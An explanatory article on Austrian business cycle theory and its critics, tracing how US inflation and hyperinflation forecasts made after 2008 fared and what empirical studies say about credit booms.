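# Austrian business cycle and hyperinflation forecasts for the United States and their track record

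## The Austrian school and what it forecast

The Austrian school of economics began in Vienna in 1871 and now has its main centres in American universities. Much of its fame outside the profession comes from two warnings: that a boom fuelled by cheap credit ends in a bust, and that a government which keeps borrowing and creating money eventually ruins its currency. In March 2009, the Federal Reserve (the US central bank, or Fed) was fighting the financial crisis with newly created money. In an article that month, the economist Robert Murphy predicted double-digit price inflation for at least a decade, a forecast he quotes in *Did I Ever Predict Hyperinflation?* The annual rate never reached 4 percent over the next ten years.

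Murphy belongs to the Austrian school but did not speak for it. Its members disagreed about inflation, sometimes at length and in public, and many of the best-known warnings came from people who were not economists.

### The school and its followers

In *Principles of Economics* (1871), Carl Menger argued that a good's value depends on how people judge the worth of one more unit of it, rather than on what it cost to make. He also distinguished consumer goods from the goods used to produce them, such as the ore used to make a car, and stressed that production takes time. Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who served several terms as Austria's finance minister, built a theory of capital and interest on that point about time. Ludwig von Mises added money and banks in 1912. He and F. A. Hayek then developed Austrian business cycle theory, which holds that credit expansion at too low an interest rate causes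 a boom in unsustainable investment that ends in a bust. Hayek shared the Nobel prize in economics in 1974. Murray Rothbard, an American follower of Mises, restated the system in *Man, Economy, and State* (1962) and tied it to a libertarian politics that rejected the state entirely. Hayek accepted a role for the state, and admirers of Rothbard and Hayek still argue over which of them was the truer Austrian.

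The name began as an insult that German rivals aimed at Menger's circle. Peter Boettke, an economist at George Mason University in Virginia, notes in his entry on the school for the online library Econlib that no Austrian university has supplied a leading figure since the 1930s. They have come instead from the London School of Economics, New York University, Auburn and George Mason. Boettke grants that one could reasonably argue that the label no longer means anything.

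The school's standing has risen and fallen. In *The History of a Tradition*, Boettke, Coyne and Newman (2016) trace this through the subject codes used to catalogue economics papers. The school is classed as neoclassical, and so respectable, before 1925, and as "heterodox" after 1950, alongside Marxism. More recently it also gained a second entry among the general models of the whole economy. Boettke and his co-authors count three postwar episodes that brought the school new attention: Hayek's prize and the breakdown of the Keynesian consensus in the 1970s, the collapse of communism, and the crisis of 2008, which revived interest in its theory of booms and busts.

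They also describe the school's awkward dependence on "amateur enthusiasts". Lay readers and private foundations kept the tradition alive when universities had little interest in it. But they complain that the internet has persuaded these enthusiasts that they can do the economists' work themselves. They mention Ron Paul, the former congressman whose attacks on US economic policy after 2008 made the school prominent in public debate. All three wrote as George Mason academics and have an interest in separating academics from amateurs. The distinction is still useful for judging the school's forecasting record, because the two groups work under different incentives.

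Peter Schiff, for instance, ran a brokerage, Euro Pacific Capital, and wrote popular investment books. The *Peter Schiff* page of the Mises Institute, which is in Auburn, Alabama, and promotes the views of Mises and Rothbard, calls him a "dedicated student" of the school. Marc Faber, an investor whom people often group with the Austrians, told Bloomberg in May 2009 that he was "100 percent sure" of American hyperinflation. He argued that a growing public debt would make the Fed reluctant to raise interest rates, which does not depend on the Austrian theory of booms. *Nut Says Moon Is Made Of Cheese, Bloomberg Reports* (2009), a scornful column in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, pointed out that Faber was buying gold at the time, and that investors who make predictions in the press usually stand to gain if others believe them. A forecast from an investor who owns gold can still be right,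 but it is weak evidence of what the theory implies.

The term "Austrian forecaster" therefore has to cover both economists of the school and commentators who say they base their forecasts on its theory. Murphy, an economist who also writes for a popular audience, belongs to both groups. The academics have another reason to avoid predictions with specific dates, since Boettke describes the aim of the human sciences as "intelligibility, not prediction". On that view, an economist can explain why a boom was unsound without being able to predict the month it will end.

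### Three claims that people run together

Arguments about the school's record usually involve three separate claims, and critics who refute one often believe they have refuted all three. The first is the theory that credit booms end in busts. The second is the historical claim that the American recession which began in December 2007 was such a bust. The third is the forecast that US debt and money creation will bring high inflation or, in the bolder version, hyperinflation.

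The theory concerns relative prices, so it does not require consumer prices to rise fast. Cheap credit makes a housing development or a mine look profitable when it would not be at an interest rate that reflected people's actual saving. Such mistakes can accumulate while the average price of groceries hardly changes. Murphy relied on this point in 2014, when he discussed his failed forecast in a symposium that he excerpts in *“Reason” Symposium on Predictions of Price Inflation*. He recalled that in the 1920s the American economist Irving Fisher took steady consumer prices as proof that the Fed was doing well, while Mises saw a crash coming.

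The theory also does not settle what caused the 2008 recession. Someone who accepts it can still blame bad regulation or a banking panic if interest rates were not too low beforehand. It is also possible to believe that reckless lending caused the crash but reject Mises's account of how.

The inflation forecast needs the most extra premises. In the Econlib entry, Boettke states the school's view that prices rise when the supply of money grows without a matching growth in the demand for money, meaning the wish to hold it instead of spending it. A forecaster must therefore guess how much money frightened banks and households will want to hold, and the theory of booms does not supply the number. Steven Horwitz, another economist of the school, made this point to Murphy in a comment on *Murphy Inflation Smackdown* (2012), the blog post in which Murphy admitted that he expected to lose a $500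 bet on inflation. Horwitz wrote that the two of them might share the same Austrian model, but that anyone who expected banks to go on wanting more reserves would have taken the other side of the bet.

Paul Krugman, a Keynesian (an economist who traces recessions chiefly to a shortage of spending), argued that a failed inflation forecast counts against the theory behind it. *Learning From Brad DeLong and Paul Krugman* (Murphy, 2013) quotes his argument that if recessions come from damage to supply and not from weak demand, it is "more or less inescapable" that a huge creation of money will push prices up. Murphy replied that a misdirected boom can leave the economy able to produce less at the same time as people rush into dollars and government bonds, which holds prices down.

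This argument was not invented for the occasion, although it sounds like an excuse from a man who had just lost his bet. In *Why Credit Deflation Is More Likely than Mass Inflation* (2010), published two years earlier, Vijay Boyapati used Austrian business cycle theory to explain why banks would be reluctant to lend after the crash. He concluded that a controlled contraction of credit was more likely than mass inflation or hyperinflation. Krugman's "inescapable" is therefore too strong, because at least one writer had used the same theory to reach nearly the opposite forecast before the result was known.

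Even those who expected prices to soar differed widely on how far they would rise. Murphy denies that he ever predicted hyperinflation. When asked how bad things might get, he spoke of a fivefold rise in prices, and in June 2009, when pressed for an annual figure, he guessed that official inflation would reach about 25 percent. The same month he criticised Faber for comparing the United States to Zimbabwe. His July 2009 article for Mises Daily, *Mish Should Ditch His Deflation Fears*, complicates the denial a little. In it he asked whether advocates of sound money were predicting "hyperinflation or massive deflation" and said that he was much more worried about the former. He was expressing a worry rather than making a forecast, however, and the specific numbers he gave all fall far below hyperinflation.

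The "Mish" of that title is Mike Shedlock, a financial blogger who expected deflation. Murphy was not sure whether Shedlock formally counted as an Austrian, but Shedlock argued from Austrian definitions of money and shared the school's dislike of bailouts. *Has Mish Deflated the “Inflationistas”?*, also by Murphy for Mises Daily, quotes Shedlock writing in July 2010 that the United States was "back in deflation" and that hyperinflation "remains a pipe dream". Consumer prices were then rising by a little over 1 percent a year, but Shedlock used "deflation" to mean a shrinking total of money and credit, with loans valued at market prices.

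### Money, debt and prices

Many Austrians use "inflation" in an older sense, to mean an increase in the quantity of money, and regard rising prices as its effect. Most other people mean the rise in prices, and the difference often causes confusion. The usual American measure of price rises is the consumer price index (CPI), which tracks the cost of a basket of goods and services that households buy. CPI inflation is the change in the index, over twelve months unless otherwise stated. The "headline" figure covers the whole basket, while the "core" figure leaves out food and energy, whose prices are volatile. When the economist Brad DeLong mocked Murphy's lost bet with a chart of core inflation, Murphy rightly objected that they had bet on the headline figure. Headline inflation had almost reached 4 percent, still far below what Murphy needed to win.

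Money also has more than one measure. The monetary base is currency plus the reserves that banks hold at the central bank. Broad money, or M2, is currency plus the bank deposits and similar balances that households and firms can spend easily. Households and firms can't spend bank reserves, which banks use mainly to settle payments with one another.

Quantitative easing (QE), in which a central bank buys large amounts of bonds with newly created reserves, affects both measures, though not always equally. If the Fed buys a $1 million bond from a pension fund, it credits $1 million to the reserve account of the fund's bank, and the bank credits $1 million to the fund's deposit. The base and broad money each grow by $1 million. If a bank sells its own bond, it receives the reserves but nobody's deposit changes, so only the base grows. Any further growth in deposits has to come from other sources,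 mainly new bank loans.

Writers on all sides have blurred the difference between the monetary base and the money supply. *Top Economists Answer* (2014), the libertarian magazine Reason's introduction to the symposium in which Murphy took part, described QE as having quadrupled "the money supply". That was true of the monetary base, but broad money grew by only about half over the same years. Shedlock was more careful. In *Hyperinflation Silliness (Times Two)* he responded to a hyperinflation forecaster who had offered a chart of the base as proof. He pointed out that $2.2 trillion of it lay idle at the Fed, almost as if the Fed had printed the money and "buried it at the bottom of the ocean". He preferred a measure that some Austrians call the true money supply, which counts only money available on demand. They disagree about whether to include savings accounts, since banks may in principle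 ask for thirty days' notice. With savings accounts included, the measure had grown from $5.3 trillion in December 2007 to $12 trillion when he wrote, or about 10 percent a year. Shedlock thought it reasonable to complain of inflation in the old sense on that basis, but saw no grounds for predicting hyperinflation.

A government's deficit is the amount by which its spending exceeds what it collects in a single year, and its debt is the total it still owes from past borrowing. A government that borrows $1 trillion one year and $500 billion the next has halved its deficit, but its debt still rises by $500 billion in the second year. Neither figure measures the quantity of money, because government borrowing creates new money only if the central bank or a commercial bank buys the bonds. When the Treasury sells a bond to a saver and spends the proceeds, existing deposits change hands.

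### How fast is hyperinflation?

Economists mostly define hyperinflation by the threshold Phillip Cagan set in 1956, price rises of at least 50 percent a month. The economist Michael Salemi gives the example of an item that costs $1 on January 1. At 50 percent a month, compounding raises its price to about $130 a year later.

| Rate of price rises | Price of a $1 item after a year | What $10,000 in cash then buys, at the old prices | Time for prices to double |
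|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent a year (the Fed's target) | $1.02 | $9,804 | 35 years |
| 9.1 percent a year (US peak, June 2022) | $1.09 | $9,166 | 8 years |
| 10 percent a year | $1.10 | $9,091 | 7 years |
| 14.8 percent a year (US peak, March 1980) | $1.15 | $8,711 | 5 years |
| 50 percent a month | $130 | $77 | 7 to 8 weeks |

American prices rose by an average of just under 1.2 percent a month at the 1980 inflation peak and about 0.7 percent a month at the 2022 peak. Cagan's threshold is more than forty times the first rate and nearly seventy times the second. Hyperinflations have often gone well past that threshold. In Germany, prices more than quadrupled each month, on average, over the sixteen months ending in November 1923. In Hungary after the Second World War, they rose by about 19 percent a day, by Salemi's figures. In *World Hyperinflations*, Hanke and Krus (2012) tabulated the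 56 episodes they could document, none of which was in the United States.

International accounting rules set a lower threshold, treating an economy as hyperinflationary when prices come close to doubling over three years, or about 26 percent a year. One of Murphy's readers pointed out that his guess of 25 percent nearly qualified by this standard. It was far below Cagan's threshold, since 25 percent a year is less than 2 percent a month. Any middle-aged American had already lived through double-digit inflation, the core of Murphy's March 2009 prediction, whereas Faber was predicting hyperinflation, which no living American had seen at home.

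## How cheap credit is said to cause a boom and a bust

Production takes time, and workers need to eat before it is finished. Workers who spend years digging a mine can be fed only if other people consume less than they could. In a market economy, people do this by saving, which means they spend less than they earn and lend out the difference. Austrian business cycle theory describes what happens when loans are made without this saving behind them.

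Mises set out the theory in *The Theory of Money and Credit* (1912), and Hayek gave it its best-known form in *Prices and Production* (1931), a book of lectures from the London School of Economics. Roger Garrison warns in *The Austrian Theory in Perspective* (1996) that no single version is canonical. Mises took the idea that banks can lend too cheaply from the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, who had mainly studied how this affects the general price level. Mises asked how it affects the kinds of things firms build, so he needed the older Austrian work on capital and time.

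### Saving, banks and the natural rate

In Austrian theory, the interest rate coordinates saving and investment. When households save more, lenders have more to lend and the rate falls. The lower rate makes longer projects worth starting, and the drop in household spending frees the labour and materials those projects need. The natural rate of interest is the rate at which the amount people choose to save equals the amount firms choose to invest.

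Banks can break the connection because they can lend by writing new deposits into borrowers' accounts, without anyone saving first. A bank that did this alone would soon run short of cash, since its borrowers would pay customers of other banks, and those banks would ask for settlement. Mises therefore assumed that all banks expand together, so their claims on each other largely cancel out. Lenders who have only savings to lend must then match the lower rate or lose their borrowers. In most modern versions of the theory, the central bank coordinates the expansion by supplying every bank with cheap reserves.

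The market rate is now below the natural rate. Firms respond as they would if households had saved more, because they pay the same rate in either case. Mises later restated the theory in his treatise *Human Action*, where he wrote that the drop in interest "falsifies the businessman's calculation".

### Why long projects gain most

A firm deciding whether to fund a project compares the cost with the present value of the payoff, which is the sum that would grow to that payoff if the firm lent it at interest. At an interest rate of *r*, a payment of *P* due in *t* years has a present value of *P* / (1 + *r*)^*t*. Suppose a shop refit and a mine each cost 100. The refit pays 107 after one year, and the mine pays 160 after ten years.

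| Project, each costing 100 | Value today at 6 percent | Value today at 3 percent | Gain from the cut | Rate at which it breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refit, pays 107 in one year | 100.9 | 103.9 | 3 percent | 7 percent |
| Mine, pays 160 in ten years | 89.3 | 119.1 | 33 percent | 4.8 percent |

Suppose a firm is considering two projects: refitting a shop, which has to cover interest for one year, and opening a mine, which has to cover it for ten. At an interest rate of 6 percent, only the refit is worth doing. If the rate falls to 3 percent, both are profitable and the mine is much the better investment, even though the ore, the machinery and the customers have not changed. The lower rate helps the mine far more because its interest compounds over ten years.

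The mine is a good idea if the rate fell because people chose to save more, but a malinvestment if it fell because banks created credit. A malinvestment looks profitable only because credit is artificially cheap. It is the wrong kind of investment, and it can occur even if total investment hardly changes. Mises gave the example of a business that earns 4 percent, which nobody would start when loans cost 4.5 percent but somebody would at 3.5 percent.

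### How the boom turns

The mining firm and other firms with long projects hire workers and buy steel. They bid up wages and the prices of producers' goods, so for a while the boom looks like general prosperity. But the workers have not decided to save a larger share of their pay, and the lower interest rate gives them less reason to. They spend their higher wages on food, clothes and housing after labour and materials have moved away from producing them.

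Mises described the result as a shortage of the goods that support people while they work. The stock of consumer goods runs down before the new mines and factories can add to it. Consumer goods would become more expensive and producers' goods cheaper, and people would have to consume less, though he didn't expect shops to empty suddenly.

Hayek pictured production as a series of stages, from mining and smelting to the shop counter. He drew it as a right-angled triangle, with production time along one side and the value of the finished consumer goods along another. More saving lengthens the time side, and cheap credit does the same for a while. Heinz Kurz (2015), a critic of the theory, describes the reversal in *Capital Theory, Crises, and Business Cycles*. Fewer consumer goods reach the market, but people want as many as before, so prices rise and making these goods becomes more profitable.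 Firms close to the consumer can then outbid the miners for labour and materials, and the long projects stop for lack of both.

Mises and Hayek differed over whether interest rates have to rise. Mises thought they would, because borrowers would want more credit and lenders would ask for compensation once money was losing its value. In *Economics as a Coordination Problem*, a study of Hayek that Econlib has republished, Gerald O'Driscoll argues that Hayek's crisis does not require a rise in the interest rate, only that consumer spending catch up and pull resources away.

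A firm may need to face both a higher rate and higher costs before it abandons a project. Suppose that the mining firm spends 10 at once and owes the remaining 90 a year later, and that the rate returns to 6 percent just before the second payment. The 160 is now nine years away and has a present value of 94.7. The firm should still finish the mine, because 94.7 is more than the 90 it has left to spend, even though the venture as a whole has lost money. But if the boom has raised construction costs by 10 percent, finishing costs 99 and the firm does better to abandon the site. If the rate had stayed at 3 percent, the 160 would have been worth 122.6 and the firm would have continued even at the higher cost.

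Some malinvestments are abandoned, and others survive as businesses that earn less than their owners hoped. Mises counted both as losses to the whole community, because the labour and materials could have met more urgent wants. Part of the loss is permanent, since nobody can recover the steel and wages that went into a mine shaft.

Banks can delay the bust by lending still more at still lower rates. Mises argued that each new round makes money lose value faster, which puts more upward pressure on interest rates. He said that an expansion with no end in sight ends in a panic as people rush to get rid of their money, which he later called the crack-up boom. Garrison concludes that a central bank that has let a boom run for years cannot achieve a "soft landing".

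### What the theory predicts and what it leaves open

According to the theory, credit first grows faster than saving, and interest rates fall or fail to rise. Prices of producers' goods rise first, then wages, then consumer prices. After that, borrowing or building becomes more expensive and projects begin to fail. Failures should be most common in industries that are far from the consumer or make very durable things, such as mining, heavy machinery and construction. Businesses such as grocers and barbers should be affected much less.

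The large swings in those industries are weak evidence for the Austrian theory on their own, because rival theories predict them too. Keynes also thought investment spending was especially unstable, but he blamed the changing moods of business. The Austrian theory is more distinctive in predicting that producers' prices rise and then fall relative to consumer prices, and that credit moves first. Economists have tested both predictions statistically.

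The theory does not predict when a boom will end. A boom lasts as long as banks are willing to expand credit and borrowers are willing to take it, which the theory does not determine. Garrison says that exactly how things go wrong, and when people find out, depends on institutions and on what policymakers and investors do. A forecaster who names a year is therefore adding a judgement about the Federal Reserve to the theory.

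The theory also does not predict how deep the slump will be. Gottfried Haberler, an Austrian economist whose 1932 essay Garrison was introducing, argued that misdirected investment makes a downturn inevitable but cannot by itself explain its length or severity. He attributed much of both to "secondary" troubles, such as a collapse in the money supply, which may or may not accompany a crisis.

The theory also leaves open whether consumer prices rise, as Murphy's example of the 1920s illustrated, and O'Driscoll attributes the same view to Hayek. If output and total spending both grow by 3 percent in a year, average prices can stay the same while cheap credit steers more of the output into mines. Mises put more weight on the falling value of money, but he too thought it accompanied the misdirected investment rather than caused it. Garrison wrote in 1996 that applying the theory to the economy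 of the day would give "little play to the fear of hyperinflation". He thought budget deficits were the bigger problem.

### Would prices not simply rise together?

John Hicks, one of several well-known economists who took up the theory in the 1930s and later dropped it, pointed to a gap in the argument in *The Hayek story* (1967). If banks create credit and every price and wage immediately rises in the same proportion, no industry can outbid another, and nothing gets built that would not have been built anyway. A real boom can happen only if some prices or wages lag behind others.

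The usual Austrian answer is that new money always reaches some people before others. The borrower spends it first, then the steelworker, then the baker. But this lag probably lasts weeks or months, while the booms in question last for years, so the answer works only if new credit keeps flowing and keeps borrowers ahead of everyone else. O'Driscoll's account of Hayek includes such a flow, with repeated injections of credit sustaining the stretched production process. On this reading, a single cut in interest rates does little, and a forecaster should watch whether credit keeps growing.

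Critics also thought it odd that Hayek began a theory of slumps by assuming that all workers and machines were already in use. Under that assumption, a new mine could only take them from somewhere else. O'Driscoll defends the assumption as a simplification, meant to isolate what happens in any upswing as the economy nears full employment. The defence is reasonable, but it limits where the theory applies. When many people are out of work, cheap credit can put them to work on a mine without taking workers from other businesses.

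### Sraffa on forced saving and the natural rate

Keynes called *Prices and Production* "one of the most frightful muddles I have ever read". He had a grievance, since Hayek had just published a hostile review of his *Treatise on Money*. The two then exchanged letters for weeks, but Keynes never learned to his satisfaction what Hayek meant by voluntary and forced saving (Grieve 2008, *Keynes, Sraffa and the Emergence of the General Theory*). Piero Sraffa, an Italian economist at Cambridge who knew the Austrian literature far better than Keynes, took over and published his attack in the *Economic Journal* in March 1932.

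Sraffa also criticized Hayek's account of forced saving. Hayek accepted that a credit boom produces real capital. Rising prices make people whose incomes lag consume less than they intended, and borrowers use what those people gave up. He thought the new capital could not last, because consumers would return to their old habits once their incomes recovered. Sraffa replied that the boom had moved wealth from one group to another, and that the losers could not consume capital that now belonged to someone else. Since the distribution of wealth helps determine how much a society saves, the economy had no old equilibrium to return to. The economist David Glasner, writing on his blog Uneasy Money (2011), adds Sraffa's further point that the larger stock of capital might itself lower the natural rate until it met the rate the banks had set.

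Gordon Tullock, an economist sympathetic to free markets, made a similar point in *Why the Austrians Are Wrong about Depressions* (1988). He argued that if people build more factories during the boom, they should have more factories afterwards, and what Austrians call a depression should be a period of high employment and rising living standards. Garrison answers that Tullock treats capital as a single quantity. Capital consists of particular things that have to fit together, so half a railway does not raise living standards half as much as a whole one.

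That answer works well for projects that are still unfinished when the credit stops, but much less well for completed ones, such as houses that are ready to live in. Mises had conceded part of Sraffa's case twenty years earlier, when he allowed that new bank money could shift wealth in ways that raised saving and lowered the natural rate. He then set that possibility aside as "a different one" from the case he wanted to study. So a credit boom is likely to lead to a bust, though Mises claimed it was certain to.

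Sraffa also criticized the idea of a single natural rate. He showed that if loans were made in goods instead of money, each good could have its own interest rate. Suppose that after a bad harvest wheat sells for 110 a sack today and 100 for delivery in a year, while loans of money cost 5 percent. Someone with 100 sacks can sell them for 11,000, lend the money, collect 11,550 a year later and buy 115.5 sacks. The interest rate on wheat is therefore 15.5 percent. Cotton, whose price nobody expects to change, has a rate of 5 percent. Banks did not cause this difference, and it will last until farmers have grown enough wheat to bring the price back to normal. Sraffa argued that it makes no sense to tell bankers to match "the" natural rate if there are as many natural rates as there are goods.

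Hayek's response was weak. Glasner and Zimmerman (2021), in *The Sraffa-Hayek Debate on the Natural Rate of Interest*, agree that he failed to meet the objection, and point to a later answer from Ludwig Lachmann, another economist of the Austrian school. One can reply by allowing for the change in the price of wheat. The lender of 100 sacks gets back 115.5, but the price of a sack has fallen from 110 to 100, so wheat worth 11,000 has become wheat worth 11,550. That is a gain of 5 percent, the same as on cotton. The rates differ only because people expect prices to move differently, and the underlying return is the same.

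The reply preserves the concept of a natural rate but makes it much harder to use. A loan at 5 percent is cheap if people expect prices to rise by 4 percent a year and expensive if they expect prices to fall. In *Both Sraffa and Hayek Were Right and Wrong About the Natural Rate* (2012), Glasner goes further and argues that any money rate can be the natural one if people's expectations about prices are consistent with it. A low Federal Reserve rate therefore does not by itself show that credit is too cheap. Anyone who says it is must also estimate what borrowers expect and how much households would choose to save, and nobody can look up either number.

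### Why would investors keep being fooled?

Critics object that investors should have learned not to be misled by low rates, since Mises published his theory more than a century ago. Tullock accepted that low rates might mislead businesspeople the first couple of times, but thought they would probably learn eventually. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, asks in his essay *Why I Am Not an Austrian Economist* why anyone would base a long project on the assumption that a temporary interest rate will last. An article in Mises Daily, the Mises Institute's own outlet, ranks this objection among the most cogent criticisms of the theory.

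Suppose investors in the mine example know that the rate will be 3 percent for two years and 6 percent for the eight years after that. A ten-year loan will then cost about 5.4 percent a year. At that rate, the mine's 160 is worth less than 95 today, which is below its cost of 100, so nobody digs. The mine is worth digging only if investors believe that cheap credit will last for at least about four years. The theory therefore works only if many investors make the same mistake at once about how long the low rate will last.

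Anthony Carilli and Gregory Dempster answered in 2001 that investors can understand the theory and still feed the boom. They compared this to a prisoners' dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but everyone would be better off if all held back. A firm that refuses cheap credit leaves the profits to its rivals and still has to live through the bust, because its refusal does not prevent the boom. If the rate is still 3 percent after a year, the mine that cost 100 is worth 122.6, so an owner who is certain that a crash is coming can still profit by selling it then.

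The dilemma explains why well-informed people join in, but the last buyer still makes the mistake of thinking the boom has longer to run. That mistake is more plausible than ignorance of the theory, because the theory gives no date for the bust. Anthony Evans and Toby Baxendale added in 2008 that not every investor needs to be wrong, because cheap credit may attract the borrowers with the poorest judgement while careful ones stay out.

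Neither answer is specific to central banks. People will buy an overpriced asset in the hope of reselling it, whether cheap credit or excitement about a new technology started the boom. Both answers also make the size of the boom depend on how many people believe they can sell in time, which a forecaster cannot work out from the theory. Mises seems to have partly recognized this difficulty. Garrison quotes him writing in 1943 that the theory had become so well known that businesspeople now met booms with "greater skepticism". If he was right, booms should have become milder as the theory spread. *Toward a General Theory of Error Cycles*, a 1998 article in the school's own *Quarterly Journal of Austrian Economics*, argued that Mises's theory does not hold in every case and so lacks the logical certainty he demanded of economic laws.

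### Krugman and the "hangover theory"

In a December 1998 article for Slate, Paul Krugman attacked theories that treat slumps as a consequence of earlier excess, calling them the "hangover theory". He accepted that investors sometimes build too much and regret it, citing Boston's property market as an example, but he denied that this explains recessions.

Krugman starts with the fact that everything one person spends is income for another, so total spending equals total income. In an economy that spends 80 on consumption and 20 on investment, if investment falls to 15, income can stay at 100 only if consumption rises to 85. A slump in investment should then come with a boom in consumption, but in a real recession almost every industry shrinks together. He argued that this happens because people try to build up their cash. The missing 5 goes unspent, incomes fall to 95, and the slump spreads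 to businesses that had nothing to do with the original mistake. His remedy is for the central bank to supply the extra money that people want to hold.

He also considered the reply that unemployment rises because workers need time to move from building mines to baking bread. He pointed out that workers had to move in the opposite direction during the boom, and that nobody lost a job then.

A post on the economics blog Interfluidity gives a convincing answer to that last point. During a boom, employers in growing industries know what they need and hire people away from other jobs. During a bust, employers know where workers are no longer useful but not where they would be useful instead, and finding out takes time and failed experiments. The post does not claim that this happens after every boom. Industries often rise and fall without causing mass unemployment, as the recording industry did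 after the compact disc.

Garrison's reply, *Contra Krugman*, first objects to the label. He argues that a theory in which a boom causes its own reversal is hardly unique to Austrians, and that Krugman's description would also cover work by Milton Friedman, Edmund Phelps and Robert Lucas. He is right, and this makes the theory harder to dismiss as a morality tale, but it does not explain why retail and construction should both suffer in a bust.

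Garrison's later work offers an explanation for why consumption and investment fall together in a bust, which is that both had risen during the boom. Cheap credit encourages firms to invest more and households to save less, so both kinds of spending rise. The economy manages this for a time by working people and machines harder than anyone can sustain. Joseph Salerno, another economist of the school, also argues that both rise and then fall, but he attributes this to changes in wealth. Low interest rates push up the prices of houses and shares, so their owners feel richer and spend more. When prices fall, they realize they were never that rich and cut back, as firms do.

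This answers Krugman's point about the shops, but it conflicts with the older version of the theory. In Hayek's version, the boom takes resources away from consumers, and the bust comes when they get them back. In the newer version, consumers spend freely from the start. The two versions therefore predict different consumer spending during a boom, so a forecaster who uses whichever one fits the data is not testing either.

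Krugman's deeper question was why the central bank should not create the money that frightened people want to hold. The Austrians are closer to him on this point than the tone of the dispute suggests. Garrison lists the authorities' "failure to stem the monetary contraction" among the things that make a bust worse. He compares the misdirected investment to the San Francisco earthquake of 1906 and the later troubles to the fires, which destroyed far more of the city. Haberler wrote in 1932 that the secondary wave might grow to "overwhelming importance". By 1976 he believed that it had done so in the Great Depression, and he no longer blamed it on the boom. Lionel Robbins, whose 1934 book on the Depression Mises had praised as the best analysis of the crisis, wrote in his autobiography that he would gladly see the book forgotten. Garrison finds these changes of mind puzzling, since an earthquake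 is still the cause of the fires that follow it. But if policymakers can stop the later contraction, the size of a boom is a poor guide to the size of the slump.

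## What the evidence says about credit booms and the 2008 recession

Nobody can observe the natural rate of interest, so tests of Austrian business cycle theory must use a measurable proxy for it. Mises thought such testing misguided because he believed that economics has no constant relations to measure. Keeler (2001), in *Empirical Evidence on the Austrian Business Cycle Theory*, quotes him on this point and then tests the theory. Several later tests have appeared in the Austrian school's own journals.

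### Tests on American business cycles

Keeler studied the eight complete American business cycles between 1950 and 1991. He used the long-term interest rate as a proxy for the natural rate, so a short-term rate far below it indicated cheap credit. To see where resources went, he compared factories that process materials such as steel and paper, which are far from the consumer, with factories that make more finished goods. If the theory is right, faster money growth should widen the gap between the two interest rates, which should shift activity towards the materials producers. Income should rise above its trend and later fall back.

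The correlations roughly followed that order. (A correlation of 1 means two series move in perfect step, and 0 means they have no linear relation.) Money growth had a correlation of 0.41 with the rate gap in the same period. A wide gap tended to come before busier materials plants (peak correlation 0.32) and higher income (peak correlation 0.45). Busy materials plants coincided with high income at first but were later followed by low income, when the correlation reached −0.56. Keeler interpreted this reversal as a sign that the boom had caused the bust.

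The support is weaker than it looks. Most theories of the business cycle also imply wide swings in industries far from the consumer, and a narrow rate gap before a recession may only show that the Fed had raised short-term rates to fight inflation. Keeler also ran Granger tests, which check whether past values of one series help forecast another, and found few significant results and no consistent pattern. To line up cycles of different lengths, he stretched or squeezed each into 17 periods, so a lag of five periods lasts nearly three years in the long cycle of the 1960s but about eight months in the short one of the early 1980s. It is hard to see why firms would have taken four times as long to respond to cheap credit in one cycle as in the other.

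Lester and Wolff (2013), in *The empirical relevance of the Mises-Hayek theory of the trade cycle*, put the theory to a harder test, using American data from 1972 to 2011 on goods grouped by their distance from the final consumer. Their statistical model separated surprise changes in monetary policy from the Fed's usual reactions to the economy and traced how each group responded to the surprises. When policy eased unexpectedly, idle resources came into use and those already in use were used more intensively, but Keynesians would have expected the same.

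In Garrison's version of the theory, the distinctively Austrian prediction is that the middle stages of production shrink relative to both ends during a boom, because consumers and long projects both bid for resources. Lester and Wolff found little sign of this in prices or quantities. Production at the two ends usually fell relative to the middle, the opposite of the prediction. They judged the evidence for the theory "at best, mixed" in the *Review of Austrian Economics*, a journal devoted to the school.

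William Luther and Mark Cohen objected that Lester and Wolff had measured monetary policy by the federal funds rate, the rate the Fed steers and at which banks lend reserves to each other overnight. A low rate means policy is loose only if it is below the natural rate. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Austrian Business Cycle Theory* (2014), Luther and Cohen therefore used an estimate of the natural rate by George Selgin and colleagues. In *On the Empirical Relevance of the Mises–Hayek Theory of the Trade Cycle* (2016), they also rejected how Lester and Wolff had built their measures of production and prices. Their own results were consistent with the Austrian view, but also with other explanations.

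The objection about the natural rate is a good one and also applies to much casual commentary. It shows how much freedom researchers have to choose a natural rate, since the theory does not determine which one is right. A researcher who gets the wrong answer with one rate may get a better answer with another.

In *The time structure of production in the US, 2002–2009*, Young (2012) tried to measure the length of production directly. He ranked industries by the total output the economy needs to deliver one dollar of their final product, so industries with long supply chains score high. The average score rose after 2002, when the Fed began to hold rates below a standard benchmark, and fell during the recession. Industries with the longest chains began to shrink in 2007, while those with the shortest kept growing until 2009.

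*Interest Rates, Roundaboutness, and Business Cycles* (Gertsen 2019) extended the idea to 28 developed countries between 2000 and 2014. Interest rates below the benchmark were associated with longer production chains. The association was three to five times stronger in the five industries with the longest chains than in the five with the shortest.

These two studies come closest to supporting the Austrian mechanism itself, because they look at what the economy produced, not only how much. Both have measurement problems, however. If a car maker sells its seat factory and buys the same seats from the new owner, the chain of transactions gets longer even though the car takes no more time to build. Gertsen also assumed a natural rate of 2 percent after inflation in every country and every year. If the true rate fell over the period, as most estimates suggest, he counted some credit as cheap when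 it was not. The years from 2000 to 2014 also contain only one large worldwide boom and bust, so the 28 countries are not 28 independent tests.

Cachanosky and Lewin (2014), in *Roundaboutness is not a mysterious concept*, make the more basic criticism that most of these tests start from Hayek's triangle and so share the simplifications of a diagram he drew for teaching.

### Credit booms and financial crises

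Economists outside the Austrian school have found much stronger evidence that credit booms are dangerous. One of the best-known studies, *Household Debt and Business Cycles Worldwide* (Mian, Sufi and Verner, 2017), covered 30 countries from 1960 to 2012. When household debt rose by 6.2 percent of GDP over three years, GDP over the next three years was about 2 percent lower than it otherwise would have been. Professional forecasters repeatedly failed to predict these slowdowns, which fits the Austrian claim that booms are based on mistakes.

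Other parts of the study fit Austrian theory less well. Household debt predicted slowdowns much more reliably than firms' debt did, whereas Mises and Hayek wrote about firms that borrow to start long projects. The slowdowns were also worse in countries with rigid exchange rates, whose central banks had less freedom to respond. Krugman would expect this if weak spending caused the slowdowns.

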